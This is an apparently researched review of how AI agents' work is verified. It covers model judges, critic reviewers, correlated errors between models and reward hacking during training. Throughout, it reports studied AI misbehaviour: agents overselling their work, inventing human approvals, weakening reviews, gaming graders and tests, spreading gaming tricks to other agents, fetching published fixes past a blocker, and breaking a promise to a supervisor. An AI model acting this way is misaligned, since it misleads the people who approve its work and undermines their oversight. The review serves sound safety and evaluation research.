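Researchers who can't check every run by hand often use two models as judges and report how often the two agree. Prasad and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge 1,258 runs, and the models agreed on 1,177 of them (93.6%).

Agreement is not accuracy, because two judges can make the same mistake. Suppose each of two judges is right about 80% of runs:

| How their mistakes fall | Runs on which they agree | Runs on which both are wrong |
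|---|---|---|
| Independently | 68% | 4% |
| Always on the same runs | 100% | 20% |

Judges with identical blind spots agree perfectly but are no more accurate for it. When two judges give opposite verdicts on a run, one of them must be wrong, so a 6.4% disagreement rate means that they are wrong about at least 3.2% of runs on average. Their actual error rate could be much higher, because both can be wrong about runs on which they agree.

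To check the judges' accuracy, the researchers compared their verdicts with labels from people who had not seen them, using 31 runs chosen to be difficult. Excluding runs where a person or a judge was unsure left 25, and each judge matched the human label on 19 of these. The judges agreed with each other on 23 runs, and their verdict matched the human label on 18 of them. If those 23 were among the 25, five of each judge's six errors were shared.

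These results don't mean the judges are only 76% accurate overall, since most runs were easier. The sample is also small, and the human labels may contain mistakes. But the agreement rate can't reveal errors the judges share, like these five. Adding a third judge, GLM-5.2, didn't solve this problem. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of runs, but it judged the same evidence, so anything misleading there could have misled all three.

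High agreement can also come from cheating being rare. One of the three tasks had data with no pattern to learn, and one judge found cheating in 11.7% of its runs and the other in 21.0%. Two judges who gave verdicts at random in those proportions would agree about 72% of the time, mostly by calling runs honest. The real judges agreed on 86.4% of the runs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.52 for this task, compared with 0.87 for all the runs.

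To measure its judges' accuracy, a team should therefore have people label a random sample of runs, including many that every judge classified as honest. The difficult cases can reveal weaknesses, but only a random sample can give an overall error rate.

### Cheating in ordinary coding sessions

Evaluations encourage cheating because the tasks are hard and it is clear to the agent that its work will be scored. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce looked for similar behaviour in real coding sessions. According to Rogero's summary, it measured "overselling", in which the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and "monitor evasion", in which the agent weakens a check or review without permission. Severe cases of each, meaning flagrant or highly consequential ones, occurred in just under 2% of sessions.

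Transluce used a model to judge 8,600 sessions and had a second model argue against each severe finding, which should have reduced false alarms. The judges were less reliable at finding omissions, such as when an agent says its work is ready without mentioning that it skipped a required review, because they have to check the whole session to establish that something is missing.

The rate of monitor evasion is hard to apply elsewhere. Many sessions had no review process to evade, so the rate may be higher where one exists. But one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user's instructions contained unusually detailed review rules. The sessions also can't show which model behaves best, because people gave different models different work.

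Agents that oversell their work can mislead the people who approve it. Some agents reported that a review had passed before it had finished, and others invented a person's approval. Someone who relies on such a report may approve the work because they believe an earlier layer has already checked it. Organisations can avoid this mistake by showing the approver test results and review decisions taken from the systems that produced them, instead of the agent's summary.

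## A separate model as reviewer

If an agent's own account of its work is unreliable, something else has to check the work, and a second model is usually the cheapest option. Meta's RADAR and Claude Code's automatic check each include one. Two experiments from autumn 2026 measured the effect of a separate reviewer, one on ordinary mistakes and the other on gaming. Separate reviewers helped in both, and more reliably than asking agents to check themselves. But different models often make the same mistakes, so a second model may miss what the first missed.

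### Four points at which to check

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking an agent's work. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions and determines when it has finished. The researchers tested seven coding models from Chinese developers on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, with three attempts per task. Terminal-Bench tasks involve typing commands, for example to set up a web server.

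The 17 designs step in at four points:

- Before the agent starts, instructions tell it to run its finished work and look at the output instead of just rereading the code.
- While it works, reminders tell it to do the same after it has edited files.
- When it tries to finish, a message asks it to check again or tells it that the task is not complete.
- Before the harness accepts the work, a reviewer model, which the researchers call a critic, inspects it and sends any objections back to the agent.

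Without extra checking, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. The table shows the range of average gains at each point, in percentage points, and the cost as a multiple of the cost without extra checking.

| Point | Designs | Terminal-Bench gain | Cost | SWE-bench gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 2 | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03 to 1.08 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
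| During the work | 3 | 3.5 to 5.4 | 0.90 to 1.12 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| On finishing | 8 | 0.7 to 6.0 | Up to 1.76 | −0.5 to 6.2 | Up to 1.56 |
| Separate critic | 4 | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13 to 1.25 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

The best self-check on finishing did almost as well as the best critic on SWE-bench Verified, but it raised the cost by about half, while the critic raised it by at most 4%. Both figures include the agent's repairs as well as the review. The critic added little cost because it was a smaller model than most of the ones it checked.

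The samples were so small that, by a rough calculation, chance could easily move one model's score by seven points and the average across all seven models by about three. The critic's gains on Terminal-Bench are probably real, but the smallest gain on SWE-bench Verified could be luck. The designs also share almost all their baseline runs, so if those runs went unusually badly, every design would look better than it is.

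In a third test, the agents built 18 visual or interactive products, such as a playable game, and people rather than automatic graders compared the results, without knowing which design had produced each one. Each critic design's win rate against unchecked work exceeded its loss rate by 13 to 24 percentage points. The designs tested at the three earlier points ranged from slightly worse than no checking to slightly better.

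### Why self-checking added less

Agents responded to the messages they received on finishing, but often didn't find the fault. One message told every agent that an automated check had found the task incomplete, although no check had been run. The agents then worked for a median of 12 to 19 more steps, depending on the model, and changed files in 86–96% of the runs. Some repaired real faults, but others damaged good work. One agent had set up a website with separate branches for its live and development versions. When asked to recheck the site, it published test content to those branches, left it there and failed the task.

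An agent can also test its work thoroughly against the wrong idea of what the work should do. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined why agents' own checks had missed errors in programs that calculate how structures bend and move. In 71 cases (28.5%), the program and the reference calculation it was tested against shared an error or an untested assumption. Kimi K3, for example, misunderstood a material property and based both the program and the expected results on that misunderstanding, so more tests of that kind would also have passed.

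Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found the same weakness in a broader comparison of 37 models on nine sets of questions. They measured what they call verifier gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers a checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from a different model family (a group of related models, such as Llama or Qwen). Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family.

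Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models gain little from a separate self-check because they already check themselves while answering. They searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers but only 1–2% of those from two older families. This explanation is plausible, though a model can write "let me check" without checking anything. All the models were small enough to run on the researchers' own machines, and none was a current frontier model.

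### What the critic did

The critic in Zhang and colleagues' experiment started in a fresh session, with no memory of having written the code. It received the task description and the agent's changes, and it could run programs in the agent's working environment but not alter the work. The researchers told it to list the task's requirements, test each one by running the work, and calculate the expected results from the task description instead of following the agent's method. They also warned it that it might have repeated the agent's mistake.

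In one task, the agent had to write a search pattern that finds dates in log lines containing a network address. Working without a critic, MiniMax-M2.5 tested its pattern, treated a failed test as wrong, changed it and then passed all 39 tests. The pattern still failed the benchmark's grader because it missed dates that came before the address. In another run, the critic tried the agent's pattern on a line with the date first and got no match. It sent this example to the agent, which fixed the pattern and passed.

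In another task, Qwen3.7-Max had to rewrite an old banking program in Python. The critic tried a transfer larger than the account balance. The new program wrote a minus sign that the old one left out, which made the account record one character too long. The agent's own tests had not covered this case. In both tasks, the critic gave the agent a specific failure it could reproduce, which is more useful than telling it to check again.

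By Afoud and Wu's standard, this critic is only advisory, because after one set of objections the harness accepts whatever the agent submits next, even if the agent has fixed nothing. In one run, the critic correctly reported that a program did not finish cleaning up after a user cancelled it, but the time limit expired before the agent had fixed the fault. Zhang and colleagues measured the success of the whole process, not the critic's false accepts and false rejects, so we can't tell from the gains how many faults the critic missed.

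One inexpensive model, Qwen3.7-Plus, served as the critic for all seven coding models. This kept costs down, and it means that differences between the coding models' gains can't be due to differences between critics. But it also means that the experiment can't show whether another critic would have been better, or whether the critic should come from a different developer. Two of the coding models were Qwen models too. Averaged over the four critic designs, their gains compare with the others' as follows:

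| Coding models | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen models | 12.6 points | 2.6 points |
| Five others | 5.7 points | 6.5 points |

The comparison doesn't clearly show whether a critic from the same family is much less useful. If it were, the Qwen models should have gained less on both benchmarks. However, they improved on Terminal-Bench with all 17 designs, including those without a critic, so their baseline scores may have been low by chance.

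### A second round or a second critic

The researchers also tested two ways of adding more review on Terminal-Bench. In one, the critic checked the work again after the agent's repairs. In the other, several copies of the same model reviewed the work without seeing one another's findings, and an objection from any of them sent the work back.

| Review | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
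| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

Four critics did almost as well as four rounds and cost about a fifth less, because the agent received all the objections together and had to resume work only once. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 60.7% to 58.3%, a drop small enough to be chance.

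The second critic added much less than the first. The baseline for this design was 56.8%, so the first critic rescued 5.9 of the 43.2 points that the agents had been losing, or about 14% of the failures. If each further critic had also rescued 14% of the remaining failures, the results would have been much better than they were:

| Critics | Expected if each rescued 14% of what was left | Measured |
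|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7% | 62.7% |
| 2 | 67.8% | 64.4% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 65.8% |

One likely reason for the shortfall is that the critics miss the same errors. Another is that some tasks are too hard for the agent, which can't fix the work even when told what is wrong. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, but in either case a third or fourth copy of the same critic adds little.

### How gaming spreads between agents

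In the second experiment, the agents do bad work because they have learned to game the grader. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, a paper from Meta and Duke University, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) asked whether this behaviour spreads to other agents. Companies increasingly have several agents build on one another's code, so one agent could learn to game the grader from another's work.

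The researchers used two graders on programming-contest problems:

- The weak grader runs the agent's files inside the test program, so those files can make it report success whatever answer the program gives.
- The strict grader runs the solution by itself, collects its answers and compares them with the correct ones, so the same methods don't work.

The researchers gave small models background documents about the testing software, then trained the models with reinforcement learning, using the weak grader for the reward. The models learned to make the test program report success. Two of them, with 12 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), became the sources other agents might learn from.

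A submission counts as a confirmed case of gaming only if its code contains a known method of making the test program report success, it passes the weak grader, and it fails the strict one. All three are required because the method might have had no effect, and a failure on the strict grader could have an innocent cause. People inspected 400 confirmed cases and found that all were gaming. But nobody did the same check for missed cases, and the rule ignores other kinds of gaming, such as storing the answers to the tests, so the rates are probably too low.

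Next, the researchers gave other models new problems, along with three, five or ten of a source model's earlier programs for reference. They told the models, truthfully, that each program had passed the automated grader on another problem. They did not ask the models to game anything. The table shows how many of each model's own submissions were confirmed as gaming when the examples came from the 14-billion-parameter source model.

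| Model given the examples | Three examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |

A small model could thus lead a much stronger one to game its tests, but the form of the example mattered. The 14-billion-parameter source's gaming looked like ordinary supporting code for tests. The other source's gaming looked unrelated to the problem, and Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in less than a fifth of its submissions.

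A low rate doesn't always show that a model is unwilling to cheat, because some weaker models may not have been able to carry out the method. GPT-5.5 was capable enough, but its rate rose once it received the test program's error messages and could try again. Testing only first attempts would have missed this increase. Of the problems it failed at first, it gamed 14.5% after seeing three examples and 24.9% after seeing ten.

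### When copying grows and when it dies out

Suppose each agent in a chain learns from the passing work of the agent before it. Let *x* be the share of that work that is gamed. The next agent looks at *k* examples, so while *x* is small, the chance that one of them is gamed is about *k* × *x*. Let *θ* (theta) be the probability that the agent games its own problem after seeing one gamed example, and *u* the probability that it passes the grader after seeing none. The gamed share of its passing work is then about

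*k* × *x* × *θ* / *u*

Each step in the chain therefore multiplies the gamed share by the propagation factor,

*R* = *k* × *θ* / *u*

A small amount of gaming grows from one agent to the next if *R* is above 1 and dies out if *R* is below 1. In the table's example, 1% of the work is gamed at the start, and the agent is equally willing to copy gaming on hard and easy problems.

| | Hard problems | Easy problems |
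|---|---|---|
| Examples shown (*k*) | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of copying one gamed example (*θ*) | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of passing without one (*u*) | 25% | 80% |
| *R* | 2 | 0.625 |
| Gamed share after three agents | About 8% | About 0.24% |

Gaming spreads on the hard problems because there is little honest work to dilute it. The formula assumes that an agent starts gaming only after seeing an example, and it holds only while gaming is rare.

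Hu and colleagues estimated *R* for Gemini 3.1 Pro on problems that it usually failed. *R* was 3.40 (95% range 1.44 to 6.34) when the gamed examples contained comments justifying the method, and below 1 when they didn't. In the chains they ran, these justifications became more common and more persuasive from one agent to the next, and the gaming grew even after its original source had left. They then mixed known correct programs into the shared work. They used the formula to predict that the gaming would stop growing when these programs made up about 53% of the candidates. The gaming grew when no correct programs were added, persisted at 36% and died out at 53% and 69%. These results fit the prediction, although there were only three chains at each level.

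A reviewer can also stop the spread by removing gamed work before the next agent sees it. If the reviewer accepts a share *a* of gamed work and a share *g* of other passing work, the factor becomes

*R* × *a* / *g*

With *R* at 3.4, a reviewer that accepts 20% of the gamed work and 90% of the rest brings the factor down to about 0.76, and the gaming dies out. If it accepts 45% of the gamed work and still 90% of the rest, the factor falls only to 1.7, so the gaming grows, but more slowly. A reviewer that rejects half of everything leaves the factor at 3.4, because strictness doesn't help unless the reviewer can tell the two kinds of work apart.

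### Reviewing gamed work

To test reviewers, the researchers had the 14-billion-parameter source model write plans for other models to turn into code. When this planner could revise its plans after each failure, the share of problems with at least one gamed submission ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 5 to 41% for Llama 3.3 70B. With an untrained planner, the share was almost zero.

They first tried self-review. Before each submission, the coding model had to check whether its program solved the problem for any valid input or only exploited the grader, and rewrite it if necessary. This reduced gaming for every model tested, but most still produced some confirmed cases.

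Another part of the study suggests why self-review is unreliable. One small model had learned to game its grader despite a prompt calling this behaviour dangerous. Afterwards, it could still identify the methods as gaming when asked about them in general, but when asked about using one itself, it often described the method as a way to *prevent* gaming. A model that justifies its own actions this way can pass its own review even if it remembers all the facts.

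Separate reviewers blocked most of the gamed work. The researchers used 13 models as both coders and reviewers and tested the pairings between them. A reviewer could reject work up to four times, and the planner and the coder received its reasons. Every reviewer reduced gamed work in the final output, and several brought it to zero or nearly zero.

Even the reviewers that let almost no gaming through rejected some correct programs. A wrongly rejected program can be resubmitted, so the error may only cause a delay, but it can also lead the agent to replace a good solution with a worse one. ImpossibleBench suggests that reviewer models may also do less well on projects larger than these contest programs.

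### What to show a reviewer

Most reviewers accepted more gamed work when told that all the automated tests had passed. This was true of every gamed program, so it didn't help them tell gamed programs from legitimate ones. Reviewers given this information generally accepted gamed work from commercial models more often than from openly available ones, perhaps because the commercial models write more convincing code.

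This complicates the advice to show an approver test results taken directly from the system, because a correctly recorded pass can still come from gaming the tests. For a reviewer model, the harness can require a pass before review and hide the result from the reviewer. The tests still block failing work, and the reviewer has to form its own judgement. When the tests are sound, hiding the result probably makes the review worse, because a pass is then real evidence that the program works.

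The evidence on showing reviewers the agent's reasoning is mixed. In their experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave some critics only the task and the changes, and gave others the full record of what the agent had written and done as well. Some critics worked from the task's requirements alone, while others also listed the agent's claims and tried to disprove them.

| What the critic saw | What guided its checks | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench gain |
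|---|---|---|---|
| Task and changes | Requirements | 6.9 points | 6.6 points |
| Task and changes | Requirements and claims | 5.9 points | 5.1 points |
| Full record as well | Requirements | 9.5 points | 3.9 points |
| Full record as well | Requirements and claims | 8.4 points | 6.1 points |

Showing the critic the full record helped on Terminal-Bench but not on SWE-bench Verified, and it made the critic 29–43% more expensive. On the visual tasks, critics did better without it. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing the critic only the task and the changes. This seems a sensible default because it is cheaper and gives the agent less opportunity to persuade the critic.

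The critic's ability to run the code may matter more than either choice. In the search-pattern and banking tasks, the critic found the fault by trying an input that the agent hadn't tried. A critic that only read the code would have had to predict the result and might have accepted the agent's mistaken reasoning. The experiment had no read-only critic for comparison, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

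### How independent is another model?

A company could choose a reviewer from a different developer, assuming it will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption using answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

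| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would also agree on those more often than chance predicts. Whatever the cause, a reviewer that finds the same wrong answer convincing will accept the agent's mistake.

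Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed on more of their errors. But so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had disclosed a connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another. A judge that compares answers with its own will mark a wrong answer correct whenever it has made the same mistake. The judges therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company. They also understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers they sometimes marked wrong.

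Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias with free-text answers. Their similarity measure is 0 when two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 when they always agree. It accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy.

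In one example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%, so a company that used this judge to choose between them would have picked the less accurate one.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. If this continues, reviewer models will catch more mistakes as they improve, but the remaining mistakes will be increasingly likely to escape every reviewer. The study can't show what causes the trend. It tested pre-2025 models on multiple-choice questions, so its findings may not apply to current agents that can run code.

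### Does a different reviewer find different faults?

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested this more directly, with 150 errors planted in 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written all 30. The reviewers were GPT-5.4, two Gemini models, and Opus 4.6 in a fresh session.

GPT-5.4 was not clearly better overall than a fresh session of the original model, but it found partly different errors. Of the errors that at least one of the two reviewers found, both found 41%, compared with 52% when the reviewers were separate sessions of the same model. Two reviews by the original model found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by each model found a combined 56.7%.

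That gain of 14 points may not come entirely from using two different models. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Song also had to exclude one set of reviews because its origin was uncertain, and the remaining reviews by the original model have no raw output to check them against. The result is a reason to try a different model as the second reviewer, but only modest evidence that using two different models helps in itself.

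A cheap reviewer from another developer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than the original model. Zhang and colleagues' cheap critic succeeded, but it was newer and could run programs to check suspected errors. The two experiments also measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A cheap reviewer is fine if it can do the job, but coming from a different developer doesn't make up for being weak at reviewing.

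### What shared errors do to a panel

With several reviewers, a company could let a majority decide. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculates how many independent votes such a panel is really worth. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ* (phi) between their errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together, the effective number of votes is

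*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes

The table applies the same correlation to panels of other sizes.

| Judges | Effective votes |
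|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |
| Unlimited | 2.56 |

The second judge adds less than half a vote. The 91 judges after the ninth together add about a third of a vote.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points because the weaker judges outvoted it. A company needs correct answers to identify the best member, but it needs them anyway to find out whether the panel is any good.

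Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Some of these items were probably ambiguous, because the people also disagreed about many of them, so judges might do better on code that has a definite right answer.

The formula applies to majority votes. If any one objection can block the work, as with Zhang and colleagues' critics, an extra reviewer can help even when it is the only one that catches a fault. This rule also produces more false rejects, because any one reviewer's mistake can block good work. Under either rule, a company can measure what a new reviewer would add by giving all the reviewers the same planted faults and counting those that only the new one catches.

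## Checks used in training: how agents learn what a checker misses

When a reviewer wrongly accepts a piece of finished work, the damage is usually limited to that piece. But if a developer trains an agent on the reviewer's verdicts, the mistake can change how the agent handles every later task, because reinforcement learning makes highly scored behaviour more likely, whether or not it deserved the score.

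A harmless case appeared in early 2026, when several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to OpenAI's explanation, which Rogero summarises, a model that scored answers for a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to those that mentioned such creatures. Training therefore produced more of these answers, and OpenAI then used some of them to train newer models. In a similar way, training made Wen and colleagues' models more convincing to people without making them much more accurate.

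### From a rare success to a habit

In GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, each training step works roughly like this:

1. The agent attempts a batch of problems, several times each.
2. The grader scores every attempt.
3. The training program compares each score with the average for the same problem.
4. It adjusts the model to make attempts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

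Suppose an agent tries a hard problem eight times. Seven honest attempts fail, and the other passes by gaming the grader. In a common version of the method, the gamed attempt gets a weight of +2.47 and each honest failure gets −0.35. On an easier problem, where five of the seven honest attempts also pass, the gamed attempt gets +0.54. The same false accept pushes the agent towards gaming more than four times as strongly on the hard problem.

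Suppose each round of training makes a method more common in proportion to how often the grader accepts it, and the agent starts by gaming one attempt in 1,000. If the grader accepts 80% of gamed attempts and 10% of honest ones, each round multiplies the ratio of gamed to honest attempts by eight.

| Round | Gamed attempts | Accepted by the grader | Problem really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
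| 1 | 0.8% | 10.6% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 33.9% | 33.7% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 80.4% | 66.3% | 2.0% |

A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would see rapid progress. The example holds the agent's honest skill fixed, though real training would improve it. But gaming can still spread faster than skill improves, because one trick may work on thousands of problems, while each problem needs its own solution.

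If honest attempts succeeded 90% of the time, each round would multiply the ratio of gamed to honest attempts by 0.89, and gaming would slowly die out. Gaming grows only if the grader accepts gamed attempts more often than honest ones. Much the same is true when gaming spreads between agents that copy one another.

### When the grader is a model

Meta's Gaia2 benchmark has agents handle email, messages and calendars on a simulated phone. Its grader compares each change an agent makes with a reference solution. Details such as which email the agent answered must match exactly, and a model judges any free text. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent trained with this grader learned to game it on search questions, where the grader had only the final message to assess. The agent filled that message with increasingly complicated code, which overwhelmed the judge into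 accepting it even though it contained no useful answer. The researchers added a check on the message's style, the same for every task, and the gaming stopped in later experiments.

On 450 runs labelled by people, 99% of those the grader accepted were real successes. But the runs came from a range of existing models, not from an agent trained against the grader. They show how the grader handles mistakes that agents happen to make, whereas training favours whichever mistakes the grader accepts. Froger and colleagues also tested the grader on deliberately altered solutions, and they note that such tests catch only behaviour that somebody has anticipated.

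Gaming a judge can also look like ordinary bad style. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team describes training a model to build web pages. When the judge saw only the source code and screenshots, the model wrote longer and longer code, because length raised its score. The team then had a program click through each finished page and showed the judge the recordings. Code length stayed stable, and the model did better on test tasks.

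Developers may be able to predict which weakness an agent will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied 14 known kinds of empty answer that some judges mark correct, such as a bare claim to be right. Their prediction uses a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers of this kind × share of those that the judge accepts

Their training runs produced 256 answers per step. With invented rates for two kinds of empty answer, the calculation looks like this:

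| Kind of answer | Share of the agent's answers | Judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 90% | 2.3 |
| B | 4% | 40% | 4.1 |

The judge is more easily fooled by A, but the agent earns more rewards from B, so B should take over first.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on a small model solving maths problems. The model almost never gave these empty answers on its own (19 times in 174,760 tries), so they first trained it on examples that included them at various rates. Before reinforcement learning began, they measured how often the resulting model produced each kind of empty answer and how often each of seven judges accepted it, and recorded the exposures. The judge's verdict was the only reward. A separate program compared the answers with the correct ones but did not affect training.

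One kind of empty answer took hold in 12 of the 33 main runs with planted examples. The researchers then ran smaller tests with only two kinds planted, or with one kind blocked.

| Runs | First exploited answer had the highest exposure | It had the highest false accept rate |
|---|---|---|
| Main runs with exploitation | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Two kinds planted | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| One kind blocked | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

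The researchers chose most of the smaller tests so that the two predictions would disagree, which makes the false accept rate look like a worse predictor than it would in general. In the core runs, the false accept rate was nearly as good as exposure at separating the answers that agents exploited from those they didn't.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in one of three. The more accurate judge was much easier to fool with a few particular answers. Exploitation also varied with problem difficulty, taking hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones.

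The method has had only a narrow test. In the control runs without planted examples, the model exploited nothing. It naturally gave empty answers so rarely that it would have needed more than 10,000 steps to earn 300 rewards for them, even from a judge that accepted them all, and the runs lasted 300 steps. A model could find rarer tricks in a larger training run, but the experiment didn't test whether exposure would predict them. Exposure also predicts only what the agent exploits first. In several runs, the agent later switched to another empty answer that the judge accepted more often. And a developer can't calculate the exposure of a trick that nobody has listed, like the one in Gaia2.

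### Coding agents that look up the fix

Training for coding agents often uses tests instead of judges to check the work. Many of the training tasks come from past bug fixes, so an agent can earn the reward by copying the published fix. Cursor found agents copying published fixes on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark.

The Qwen team removed the obvious copies of these fixes before training its model Qwen3-Coder-Next. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), late in training the agent found new ways to reach them, by reconnecting to the original project or downloading its history. The team added a blocker that refuses commands for fetching the project and sends the agent a message that they are prohibited. It didn't cut off the internet, because agents need it to install software and read documentation.

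Without the blocker, the agent learned to retrieve the fix as it became more capable. With the blocker, it learned to work for longer, increasing its average number of turns from 50 to 130. The team read through runs and concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated the gaming, but they don't say how many runs they read, and the blocker covers only one route to the answer.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in an experiment with a different model, which tended to search the task files for leftover fixes during training. Xiaomi cleaned up the files and reports no gaming in its own model afterwards.

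For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team examined which suspicious behaviours paid off during training:

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Retrieving the published solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the test machinery | 8.3% | 41.5% |

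Retrieving the solution was the only behavior that clearly beat the average, so by the arithmetic above, training should make it more common and discourage tampering. This prediction is rough because agents may tamper mostly on tasks they are already failing.

The team then trained a model with a monitor that read the agent's commands, file edits and network use, and reduced the reward for suspicious shortcuts. After each stretch of training, another agent read recent runs and added any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench, with the totals calculated from the other two rows.

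| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored model looked worse on test score alone, but its rate of passes without a flagged shortcut was 20 percentage points higher.

However, the same monitor both penalised and counted the shortcuts. An agent that had learned shortcuts missing from the list could produce the same figures. The regular updates make this less likely, but a reviewer with no part in the training would give better evidence.

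### Do agents learn to anticipate the grader?

An agent can learn a trick by repetition without any general idea of what a grader is. It might also learn, more broadly, to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Ordinary tests can't distinguish an agent that does this from one that does what its developers want, because the two behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

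In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a way to test whether a model follows the grader over the user. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. One copy's documents implied that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The documents didn't describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. If each tended towards the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader over the user.

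They applied this test to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, all without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew on average as training went on, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of those three against each other.

The researchers also tested a choice with more at stake than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but then needed the tool to finish the task. Some documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others said the opposite. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

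| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the late snapshot expected a safety test to reward honesty, it would have looked more trustworthy on that test than the early snapshot. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

Learning to game checks in training seems to make models more likely to let the grader influence their choices. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to alter the tests. The grader's average influence on one style choice rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it in the first model, and from 2 to 15 in the second.

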